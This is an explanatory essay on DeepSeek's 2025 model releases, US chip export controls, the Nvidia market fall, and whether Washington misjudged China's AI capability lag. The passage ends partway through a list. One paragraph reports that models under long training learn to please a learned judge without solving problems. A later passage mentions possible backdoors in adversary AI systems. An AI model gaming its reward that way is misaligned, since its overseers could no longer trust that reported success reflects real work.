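# DeepSeek's 2025 releases and the difficulty of estimating Chinese frontier AI capabilities

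## What DeepSeek released and why it caused surprise

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company in Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Analysts have since argued about what the surprise proves. Some say the people responsible for warning the US government failed to do so. Others say R1 arrived about when existing trends implied it would, and that the reaction was mistaken. A third group blames the habit of judging Chinese progress by the number of advanced chips China could buy.

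The argument is about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and about China's capability lag, which is the time between a US model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.

### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in the mid-2010s that used machine learning to trade shares. Firms that trade at high speed compete to reduce tiny delays in their computer systems, so they employ engineers who know how to get the most out of hardware, and they often run their own data centres. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic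 and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned that many A100s.

R1 was neither DeepSeek's first model nor its last. The table draws mainly on DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company's running record for software developers.

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | General-purpose model with the efficient design that V3 later reused |
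| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | Preview of a reasoning model, available only as a chatbot |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | Much larger general-purpose model |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model built on V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Update of V3, stronger in mathematics and code |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update of R1 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a reasoning mode and a quick mode |
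| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Fixes, among them less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental model, cheaper to run on long texts |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Successor to V3.1 in both modes |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash | New generation, in a large and a small version |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Small model on a newer design, able to read images |

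In November, two months before the markets reacted, DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its preview model matched o1-preview, the first reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, on two mathematics tests. It also promised to publish the model itself. The V3 technical report, released in December, mentioned the R1 series by name because DeepSeek had used one of those models to improve V3's reasoning.

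### How V3 and R1 work

V3 is a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which it uses only 37 billion for any given token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Many layers of the network contain a large set of small sub-networks, or "experts". For each token, the model scores every expert, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their results with those of some shared experts that handle every token. This lets the model store as much as a very large network while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one.

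A known weakness of this design is that a few experts can attract most of the tokens, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To counter this, DeepSeek added a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

Using fewer parameters per token reduces training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often report training effort in GPU-hours instead. One GPU-hour is one AI chip, usually called a graphics processing unit (GPU), running for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It counted 2.788 million GPU-hours and priced them at $5.576 million, a figure that excludes all earlier research and experiments.

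R1 starts from V3. It is a reasoning model: DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward, to make it work through a problem step by step before answering. As the company explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model attempts each question 16 times. Software then checks the results, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running a program against test cases. Each attempt gets a score relative to its group,

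A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more likely and that of the others less likely, with limits on how far the model may move at each step. Nobody has to write out model solutions. DeepSeek also chose not to let a second neural network judge the reasoning, because models under long training tend to find ways of pleasing such a judge without solving the problem.

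The company first used this procedure alone on V3's base version and called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began writing much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. But these answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started by training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. It next trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

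DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 was "on par with OpenAI-o1", the full version of OpenAI's reasoning model, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and test it. But the scores in the announcement came from DeepSeek's own testing, mostly on questions that were already public. Developers can train on such questions, by accident or on purpose, so outside testers prefer held-out benchmarks, which use unpublished questions.

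Alongside R1, the company published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. OpenAI soon said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's results to well-timed chip purchases, in-house skill with computing hardware and a series of small improvements in software and training, rather than to one decisive invention.

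### The chip restrictions

The H800 in DeepSeek's report is a product of American export controls, the rules that since October 2022 have limited the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Their declared purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), was to keep China from using such chips for advanced weapons, military planning and surveillance. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules.) The main steps up to R1's release, and what followed for the H20, were these:

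- October 2022: the first rule set limits on a chip's processing power and on its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. It stopped sales of the A100, which dates from 2020, and of the newer H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and fell outside the rule.
- October 2023: a second rule judged chips by total processing performance and by performance density, and stopped the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia then offered China a weaker chip, the H20.
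- December 2024: a third package covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, along with more chipmaking tools, and put 140 more Chinese entities under licence requirements. The H20 stayed on sale.
- 2025: in April the US government began to require a licence for the H20. In August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.

The last two entries follow the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). American officials had expected the first rule to push Chinese buyers back to the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a substitute, but it took only months. By March 2023, Nvidia was marketing the H800 as an alternative to the H100 that required no licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places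 a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the second rule as a signal to chip designers not to bother with further versions for China. From March until the second rule seven months later, Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek says it trained V3.

### The week to 27 January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. In the same week the new administration presented Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build AI infrastructure in the United States. V3 and its reported cost had been public for almost four weeks when R1 appeared, but the wider public noticed only when DeepSeek's free app climbed the charts. Over the following weekend it passed OpenAI's ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that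 R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957.

On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called this the largest one-day loss in market value by any American company, more than double the record Nvidia itself had set the previous September. The tech-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Oracle, a partner in Stargate, fell 14%. Fortune (2025) reported that the US-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, fell more than 15%.

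Until then, investors had assumed that only a handful of companies had the money and equipment to compete, and that these companies would keep buying Nvidia's best chips in vast numbers, according to *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025). A cheap Chinese model seemed to contradict both beliefs. But analysts at the investment bank Cantor wrote on the same Monday that progress in AI would increase the industry's demand for computing power, and they advised clients to buy Nvidia. By the time CSIS published its study, the share price had mostly recovered and the largest American buyers of chips had announced big increases in spending.

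Officials in Washington responded in a milder tone. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed the race would be "very competitive", and press secretary Karoline Leavitt called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The National Security Council was reviewing the implications.

### What would count as a failure

None of this shows by itself that anyone had estimated badly. An assessment failure is an error in collecting, analysing or passing on information that was available and would have changed the judgement. Analysts have not failed in this sense if they miss something a company hid so well that no reasonable effort would have uncovered it. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance and then saw it happen has not failed either, unless available evidence should have led them to give it a higher probability.

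An estimate can go wrong at four stages: collection, analysis, warning and reception. Collection fails when nobody gathers an available fact, such as High-Flyer's chip purchases or the November preview. Analysis fails when the facts are at hand but the conclusion is wrong. For example, someone who knew of the October 2022 rule might have inferred that Chinese laboratories had no good chips, without checking what Nvidia was still allowed to sell. Warning fails when a sound judgement never reaches the people who need it, reaches them too late, or is too vague to act on. Reception fails when those people get a clear, timely warning and set it aside. That fault lies with them rather than the analysts, so hiring more analysts will not fix it.

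Commentators conflated these almost at once. Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, told the national security publication The Cipher Brief that he "would hazard a guess" that US intelligence agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. He said he had not seen the intelligence reporting and was judging by how markets and policymakers had reacted. Those reactions are weak evidence of what the agencies knew, because investors do not read classified reports and a policymaker can be surprised by something an analyst wrote down months before.

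R1 upset a different belief in each group it surprised. Investors had expected AI to stay expensive and American. Policymakers had counted on export controls to protect a comfortable lead. Many AI developers thought of Chinese laboratories as good imitators, though those who followed the field closely had already been surprised by the November preview. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the day of that preview, came from someone who had thought Chinese companies "at least a year behind the frontier" and no longer knew what to think. For China specialists, the narrower question was which Chinese company would come forward, and some of them had been watching DeepSeek. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at CSIS, said people had long known that DeepSeek had a very good team.

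The fall in cost surprised some observers, but others had reason to expect it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, had estimated that better algorithms and model designs yield a threefold improvement each year. A developer who took that figure seriously in early 2024 would have expected somebody to match a given model a year later with about a third of the computing power. To an investor who had never heard of the trend, V3's training cost looked like a break with everything before it. The developer could still be surprised by where the model came from, which CSIS judged to be the only real surprise. A China specialist who knew in 2022 what High-Flyer had in its data centres was better placed than either of them to anticipate that.

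## The view that Washington failed to see it coming

DeepSeek had hidden very little, and those who think Washington failed start from that fact. They reason as follows:

1. The evidence of DeepSeek's progress was public before January 2025.
2. Some people had read it, a few of them inside the government.
3. R1 still surprised senior officials of both the outgoing Biden administration and the incoming Trump administration.
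4. So either nobody in the intelligence agencies drew the right conclusion, or nobody passed it on.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* gives the fullest version of this argument. It is directed at the intelligence community, the 18 US agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates.

### The public evidence and who had seen it

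Chinese media were already publishing admiring profiles of DeepSeek in 2023. According to The Cipher Brief, they described the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), its premises in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, and the construction of a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had also written about DeepSeek several times.

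The profiles are weak clues, because an office of that size has room for perhaps two hundred desks and any start-up can announce an ambition. A technical reader would have learned far more from the models and papers that DeepSeek released in 2024. Tim Fist (2025), who directs emerging technology work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told a House Science subcommittee on 8 April 2025 that DeepSeek's impact "caught Washington off guard" even though the company had published its research and people knew that it depended on American chips.

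Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But using a chatbot is very different from assessing the company that built it, and before 20 November the chatbot offered neither V3 nor a reasoning model.

The evidence that people outside the government saw R1 coming is better. Amy Zegart, who studies technology and national security at Stanford's Hoover Institution, met a group of the university's computer scientists a couple of weeks after the first press coverage. In a conversation recorded in July 2025, she recalled that R1 had surprised none of Stanford's AI faculty, because they had been following DeepSeek for a couple of years (Economy and Zegart, 2025). Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, described a similar meeting with people from American AI companies. They had not been surprised either, although she and some of the other China specialists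 there had been.

The article in The Cipher Brief, by contrast, counts many of the leading American AI developers among the surprised. The case that Washington failed depends on which account is right. If the people who build such models did not expect R1, then the public evidence was harder to read than the argument assumes, and it seems unfair to blame intelligence analysts for reading it no better. If Economy and Zegart are right, analysts could have learned what to expect by calling Stanford. Their evidence is two meetings, both held after the event, when people could easily believe they had expected it.

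### The surprised officials

According to the same article, senior policymakers of both administrations "professed to have been surprised", but it names none of them. Three days after the market fall, the law firm Mintz's newsletter *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025) reported that President Trump had called DeepSeek's breakthrough a "wake-up call". But he might have chosen that phrase to spur on American companies, whether or not anyone had briefed him.

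Any surprise among Trump's officials is weak evidence that Washington failed to see DeepSeek coming. They had been in office for a week when the markets fell, so many had had little time to read the intelligence agencies' reports from the previous year. Surprise among Biden's officials would be stronger evidence, since they had been receiving intelligence for four years.

In *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025), Brian Chau, a founder of an AI start-up, recalls never hearing DeepSeek mentioned in Washington during 2024. Chau estimates that common knowledge in universities and industry takes about two years to reach the capital. People there believed at the time that Chinese AI was two years behind American AI, and Chau complains that Washington itself was two years behind events. However, Chau's account covers conversations among people who work on policy and doesn't show what intelligence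 analysts were writing.

Zegart named the CIA, along with markets and investors, among those R1 had surprised. This is the most direct statement on record about an intelligence agency, and Zegart specialises in the subject, but she did not explain how she knew.

The critics also disagree about where the fault lay. Fist blames analysis, saying the government had too few people with the technical skill to understand a foreign model. The article in The Cipher Brief places the fault earlier, in intelligence collection, because the agencies still devote most of their resources to traditional security threats and few to a rival's commercial technology. Chau attributes the two-year delay mainly to policymakers, who were slow to take in the information.

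Fist's further complaint depends less on guesses about secret reports. He told the subcommittee that the government's first reaction rested only on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. A prepared team could have downloaded the models and tested V3 for a month and R1 for a week before the markets fell.

### The precedent of Huawei's phone

Fist compared the episode with the 2023 release of a smartphone by the Chinese company Huawei. The phone ran on a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, and Fist said it "revealed a blind spot in our understanding of Chinese manufacturing capacity". The 7-nanometre label refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean that more transistors fit into the same area. Chipmakers produce the most advanced generations with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns using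 light of very short wavelength. China has no access to these machines. A manufacturer can still reach 7 nanometres with older equipment by printing a layer in several passes, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

The agencies had learned the lesson about chips by the following February. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) said that China was making progress at the 7-nanometre level "using existing equipment", but would struggle to make high-quality, cutting-edge chips in high volume without the newer machines. This judgement was specific and gave a reason, and readers could check it against later events.

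Greg Allen, in *DeepSeek*, his own testimony to Fist's subcommittee, also discussed Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models together. In both cases a Chinese company had done something with restricted technology that many Americans thought was beyond it. But outsiders could have known more about DeepSeek's progress, because the company put its work online as it went, while a factory can keep its progress secret until a product goes on sale. If Washington failed in both cases, it mostly failed to collect hard-to-get information about Huawei, whereas it failed to use information about DeepSeek that anyone could read.

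### What the agencies told the public

Each year the intelligence community sends Congress an Annual Threat Assessment, which deals mainly with the coming year, and publishes an unclassified version. The 2024 edition, which used information up to 22 January, was therefore the natural place for a public warning about Chinese models that year.

The agencies did write about Chinese AI in it, but they focused on other uses. They judged that Chinese firms "are already world leaders in voice and image recognition", as well as in video analytics and mass surveillance. They listed smart cities, healthcare, drug discovery and intelligent weapons among China's aims, and reported that its armed forces were studying AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems. They mentioned generative AI, which produces text and images, in connection with drug discovery, fake videos and the repression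 of dissidents, but these passages do not discuss Chinese language models.

Nobody could reasonably expect the agencies to have named DeepSeek in January 2024, when the company was six months old. Their more serious omission was language models as a whole, more than a year after ChatGPT had made them famous. The format allowed specific forecasts, but the agencies made none about Chinese AI models. In the same assessment, they projected that by 2025 China would produce 40% of all 28-nanometre chips, an older type, based on the number of new factories due to open. They also used intelligence analysts' standard terms for grading confidence, writing that China "probably" had finished more than 300 missile silos and that its growth would "almost certainly" keep slowing.

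In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 24 October 2024, President Biden credited the United States with "a head start in AI" and described competitors as "working hard to catch up". He added that they might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government support. The White House therefore expected competition, but the memorandum gave no date and no measure of how close the competitors were.

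The section on foreign threats starts from the premise that other states want "to obtain and repurpose the fruits of AI innovation in the United States". The Biden administration therefore ordered a review of national intelligence priorities to help the agencies spot foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and chipmakers. An analyst following that order would look for spies and thieves, and the order did not call for an assessment of how good China's own models were. The review was due within 90 days, by 22 January 2025, two days after R1 came out.

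A second, broader order gave the president's economic advisers 180 days to assess the competitive advantage of the American AI industry and possible risks to it. An honest assessment would have had to cover Chinese laboratories, but it was not due until April 2025. The memorandum lists "avoiding strategic surprise" as one of the benefits of American leadership in AI. For the purposes of warning, this is backwards, since a country that assumes it leads has less reason to check whether it does.

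After R1, the agencies gave the subject more space but did not become much more precise. Their 2025 assessment described a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" for China to become the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That is a judgement about China's intentions. A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and warned that other powers' "robust progress" was challenging American advantages. Defense One found AI far more prominent in this edition than in the previous two. Yet the section on AI does not mention DeepSeek or estimate how many months or years China is behind.

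In the same 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The agencies are willing to publish a count and a ten-year forecast for weapons that rival governments try to keep secret, but they have published nothing similar for AI models that anyone can download and test. They may consider this somebody else's job, or they may put their estimates only in classified reports.

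### How well the argument holds up

The most obvious difficulty is secrecy. As the article in The Cipher Brief concedes, much of the agencies' work is classified, so outsiders can hardly know what the agencies had understood about DeepSeek. In both the 2024 and the 2026 assessments, the agencies offered policymakers further information "in a classified setting", and Biden's memorandum has a classified annex that covers adversaries' use of AI, among other things. A paragraph about DeepSeek in a secret briefing in December 2024 would have left no public trace. The article infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies gave no warning about DeepSeek, but surprise is as weak evidence here as it was in Chip Usher's case.

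This view also benefits from hindsight. The Chinese technology industry is very large, and anyone writing in 2025 knows which company to look up. The article argues that analysts could have narrowed the search by following Chinese policy. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, runs the country's largest programme of "computing vouchers", which reimburses developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) of computing costs a year. Analysts who tracked such policies would have watched Hangzhou companies more closely.

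This is less convincing than it looks, because the city is large and has many technology companies, including Alibaba, one of China's largest, which also develops AI models. The article gives no evidence that DeepSeek used the vouchers, and their yearly value was about a fifth of what High-Flyer had already spent on data centres. High-Flyer's stock of A100 chips would have been a better clue, since few Chinese companies had as many.

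None of the critics has counted how many other Chinese AI companies received glowing profiles in 2023, hired well, leased large offices and then produced nothing remarkable. Settling whether Washington should have seen DeepSeek coming would require that count. If there were thirty such companies, a rule that flagged DeepSeek would have flagged them too, and officials would soon have stopped reading the warnings.

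Analysts could have given a useful warning without naming a company. In December 2024, the November preview alone gave them enough evidence to write that some Chinese laboratory would probably release a reasoning model close to OpenAI's within a few months. The hindsight objection has little force against this example, since the preview was announced publicly and analysts did not have to guess which start-up would succeed. This is the strongest argument for a failure of analysis, provided that the agencies did not in fact write such a warning.

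It is also unclear what a warning would have changed. Lawful sales of the H800 had ended in October 2023, when there was little evidence for a warning beyond press profiles. DeepSeek presumably already had its chips by the time it showed what it could do. The shock itself also seems to have changed less than one might expect. Chau observed that Washington's talking points stayed the same afterwards, with export controls and infrastructure still at the centre. Mintz reported that Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips in the days after the "wake-up call", but he hardly needed better intelligence to do that.

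Forewarned officials could at least have arranged their own tests and been ready to explain on 27 January what R1 did and did not show. Fist put DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the best American models, and it would have been reassuring to hear that from the government that day. But an assessment that was wrong despite the available evidence is still a failure, even if it did little harm and a correct one would have led to the same policy. Zegart called the episode a "near miss" for this reason. She worried about a later surprise, in some technology where China gains an advantage that the United States cannot make up.

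### Proposed remedies and what the government did

The critics propose different remedies because they diagnose the failure differently. The article in The Cipher Brief blames the intelligence agencies' priorities and proposes reorganising the agencies. It would turn a small unit in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center with authority to write analysis from all sources, plan collection and deal with private companies. Under its plan, the National Intelligence Council, which drafts the intelligence community's joint judgements, would assess the most important emerging technologies every year and brief Congress and the public on them. The CIA, the National Security Agency and others would shift resources to foreign technology, above all China's.

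According to the same article, intelligence officers who want to talk to an American company about its field must first go through several bureaucratic steps, because the agencies treat the conversation as "foreign intelligence collection". The Cipher Brief's contributor wants looser rules. If Stanford's computer scientists really did know all about DeepSeek, this cheap reform might have done more good than a new centre.

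Fist asked for a technical team to predict what unreleased models can do from published research, code and other indirect signs. The team would also interpret the specifications of foreign chips, combine secret intelligence with what American developers know, and forecast the consequences for security, especially in cyber and biological weapons. It would advise on the technical limits in export controls as well. Its members would need experience of building very large models. People with that experience are often in their twenties, and almost all of them work outside government. The median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo programme. Fist suggested housing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department with flexible hiring rules and fairly high pay.

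Fist's proposal fits the facts better in DeepSeek's case. The company had put its papers online itself, so more spying would have added little, and a few people able to read and check the papers could have corrected the first impression within days. Secret collection would matter more for a Chinese laboratory that stops publishing.

The government did something close to what Fist had asked for, using a body it already had. In 2023 the Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Under the October 2024 memorandum, the institute was to test new models before release, but only if their developers agreed. That arrangement suits American companies but gives no access to Chinese models before they are public. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its duties. According to the House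 Science Committee (2026), these now include unclassified evaluations of risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also leads the evaluation of both American and adversary AI systems, a job that, by Fist's account, nobody had done in January.

The White House added to this mandate in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the text reproduced in an online archive of AI laws, recommends that CAISI study frontier models from China and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Such evaluations concern what a model will say about Taiwan, for instance, and have little to do with its capabilities. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the plan also calls for CAISI and the security agencies to look for weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, "including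 the possibility of backdoors", which are hidden flaws that let their author take control of a system or change how it behaves. The plan directs NIST and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for such work, as Fist had urged.

Biden's October 2024 memorandum told agencies to protect American AI from foreign spies. The Action Plan tells them to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter for national security. A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called this recommendation critical because DeepSeek had caught many policymakers off guard, even though publicly available information had already indicated its importance. A practical weakness of the recommendation is that it divides the work among the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House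 science office without putting any of them in charge.

The plan also gave a reason for studying American models first. According to a passage that MeriTalk quoted, the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have, because "America currently leads on AI capabilities". This amounts to a simple forecasting method, in which analysts find out what the best American model can do, then add China's capability lag to estimate when China will match it. The estimate depends on that lag, but in March 2026, eight months later, the agencies' public assessment still contained no figure for it.

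## The view that DeepSeek was on trend and the reaction was the mistake

Several specialists said in January 2025 that V3 had cost about what they would have expected, because training had been getting cheaper for years. If they were right, informed estimates of AI progress held up, and the investors and officials who had never looked at those estimates were the ones who were mistaken. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* within days of the market fall.

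### Amodei's calculation

Developers who spend more on training get better models. In Amodei's example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower the cost of reaching each score, so a method that doubles efficiency brings the 40% model down to $5 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.68 each year, and his guess for 2025 was a factor of about four.

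He then compared V3 with American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train:

1. The cost of a given capability falls about fourfold in a year.
2. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore cost about a quarter as much a year later.
3. V3 was weaker than Sonnet. Amodei supposed that the difference was worth a factor of two, so an American company could have reached V3's level for half of Sonnet's cost in the first place.
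4. The two factors multiply, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

In general,

expected saving = r^t × q,

where r is the factor by which costs fall each year, t is the gap between the two models in years and q is the allowance for the newer model being weaker. Amodei's numbers give 4^1 × 2 = 8. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for V3, and eight times that is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than $45 million, V3 was no cheaper than the trend implied. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

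### How far the result depends on the rate

Epoch AI published its slower rate, threefold a year, in March 2024. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to predict standard collections of text equally well had fallen. It halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

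If costs fall threefold a year, the expected saving drops from eightfold to sixfold. The table shows the most Sonnet could have cost with V3 still on trend, keeping Amodei's twofold allowance. The last column uses a gap of eight months because, by Amodei's dates, V3 was trained only seven to ten months after Sonnet.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Limit with a 12-month gap | Limit with an 8-month gap |
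|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | $20 million | $17 million |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | $33 million | $23 million |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | $45 million | $28 million |
| 5.3-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | $59 million | $34 million |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, which is one reading of "a few $10M's", V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. That puts V3 on trend at both the threefold and fourfold rates if the gap was a full year, and slightly ahead at both if it was eight months. Without the twofold allowance, every limit in the table halves and V3 was ahead of the trend in every case.

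"On-trend at best" is therefore too strong. It also depends on a competitor's figures, since outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost, and Amodei did not derive the factor of two, which he called "quite generous" to DeepSeek. But the main point holds, because even with the threefold rate, the shorter gap and no allowance, V3 was less than three times cheaper than expected. Popular accounts compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions American companies were spending, a ratio in the hundreds.

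Meta's published models allow a comparison that doesn't rely on Anthropic's claims. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Llama 3 70B took about twice as much training compute as V3 and performed significantly worse. Meta released it in April 2024, eight months before V3. The trend Ho and colleagues found accounts for the halved compute but not for the better performance, so V3 was ahead of the trend relative to Meta. Epoch AI attributed the difference to design improvements that Llama lacked, but still judged DeepSeek less efficient than the leading American laboratories.

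Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached Amodei's rate in a different way. They wrote in The Wire China that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months and that hardware performance for the same cost doubles every two years. Together these gains come to about fourfold a year (2.8 × 1.4). The hardware gains probably did little for V3, however, because American companies already had the H100, on which the H800 is based.

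The larger problem is that nobody knows the rate well. Epoch AI's later review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. With a one-year gap and Amodei's allowance, the expected saving could be anywhere from 4-fold to 100-fold, and almost any cheap model would count as on trend. Progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced 72% of the efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer used in today's language models. An average over such jumps doesn't reliably predict how much improvement to expect in a particular month.

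### Why several companies could catch up on reasoning at once

The cost trend explains V3, but R1 caused the panic. Ho and colleagues left out training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, which is the kind that produced R1's reasoning. Amodei therefore needed another argument for R1, which he found much less interesting as engineering than V3.

Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million at that stage brought huge gains. Any company that already had a strong general model could easily afford this, so the richest laboratories' usual advantage hardly mattered. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models.

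Epoch AI's estimate for R1 fits this view well. It put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, with a wide margin of error because DeepSeek had not published some of the settings. Google had also released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described it as about as good as R1 and cheaper to use, yet Google's model had received none of the attention.

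R1 made copying even easier. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, pointed out that DeepSeek had needed only 800,000 examples to train its distilled models, and that anyone could now use R1 to produce more. His conclusion was less reassuring than Amodei's. He wrote in *Import AI 397* that R1 "challenges the notion" of a significant Western lead (Clark, 2025).

Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a Carnegie Endowment explainer, found it unusual how quickly DeepSeek caught up. It had an initial version of R1 a couple of months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, while Chinese companies had taken far longer to close such gaps in earlier years. Amodei's crossover argument explains why this was possible, but he published it after R1 was out, so it cannot count as a successful forecast.

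### What the headlines missed

Lennart Heim had already described the general mechanism. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguished two results of cheaper training: an "access effect", in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability, and a "performance effect", in which the developers with the most computing power use the same savings to build better models. A follower can therefore match last year's best model while the leader builds a better one.

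Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, applied this to V3 and found its low training compute "not surprising". They thought Americans should be glad that DeepSeek had trained it with 2,000 H800s and not with 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. They also listed points that the coverage had passed over:

- DeepSeek probably needed a large stock of chips for the trial and error that taught it to be efficient.
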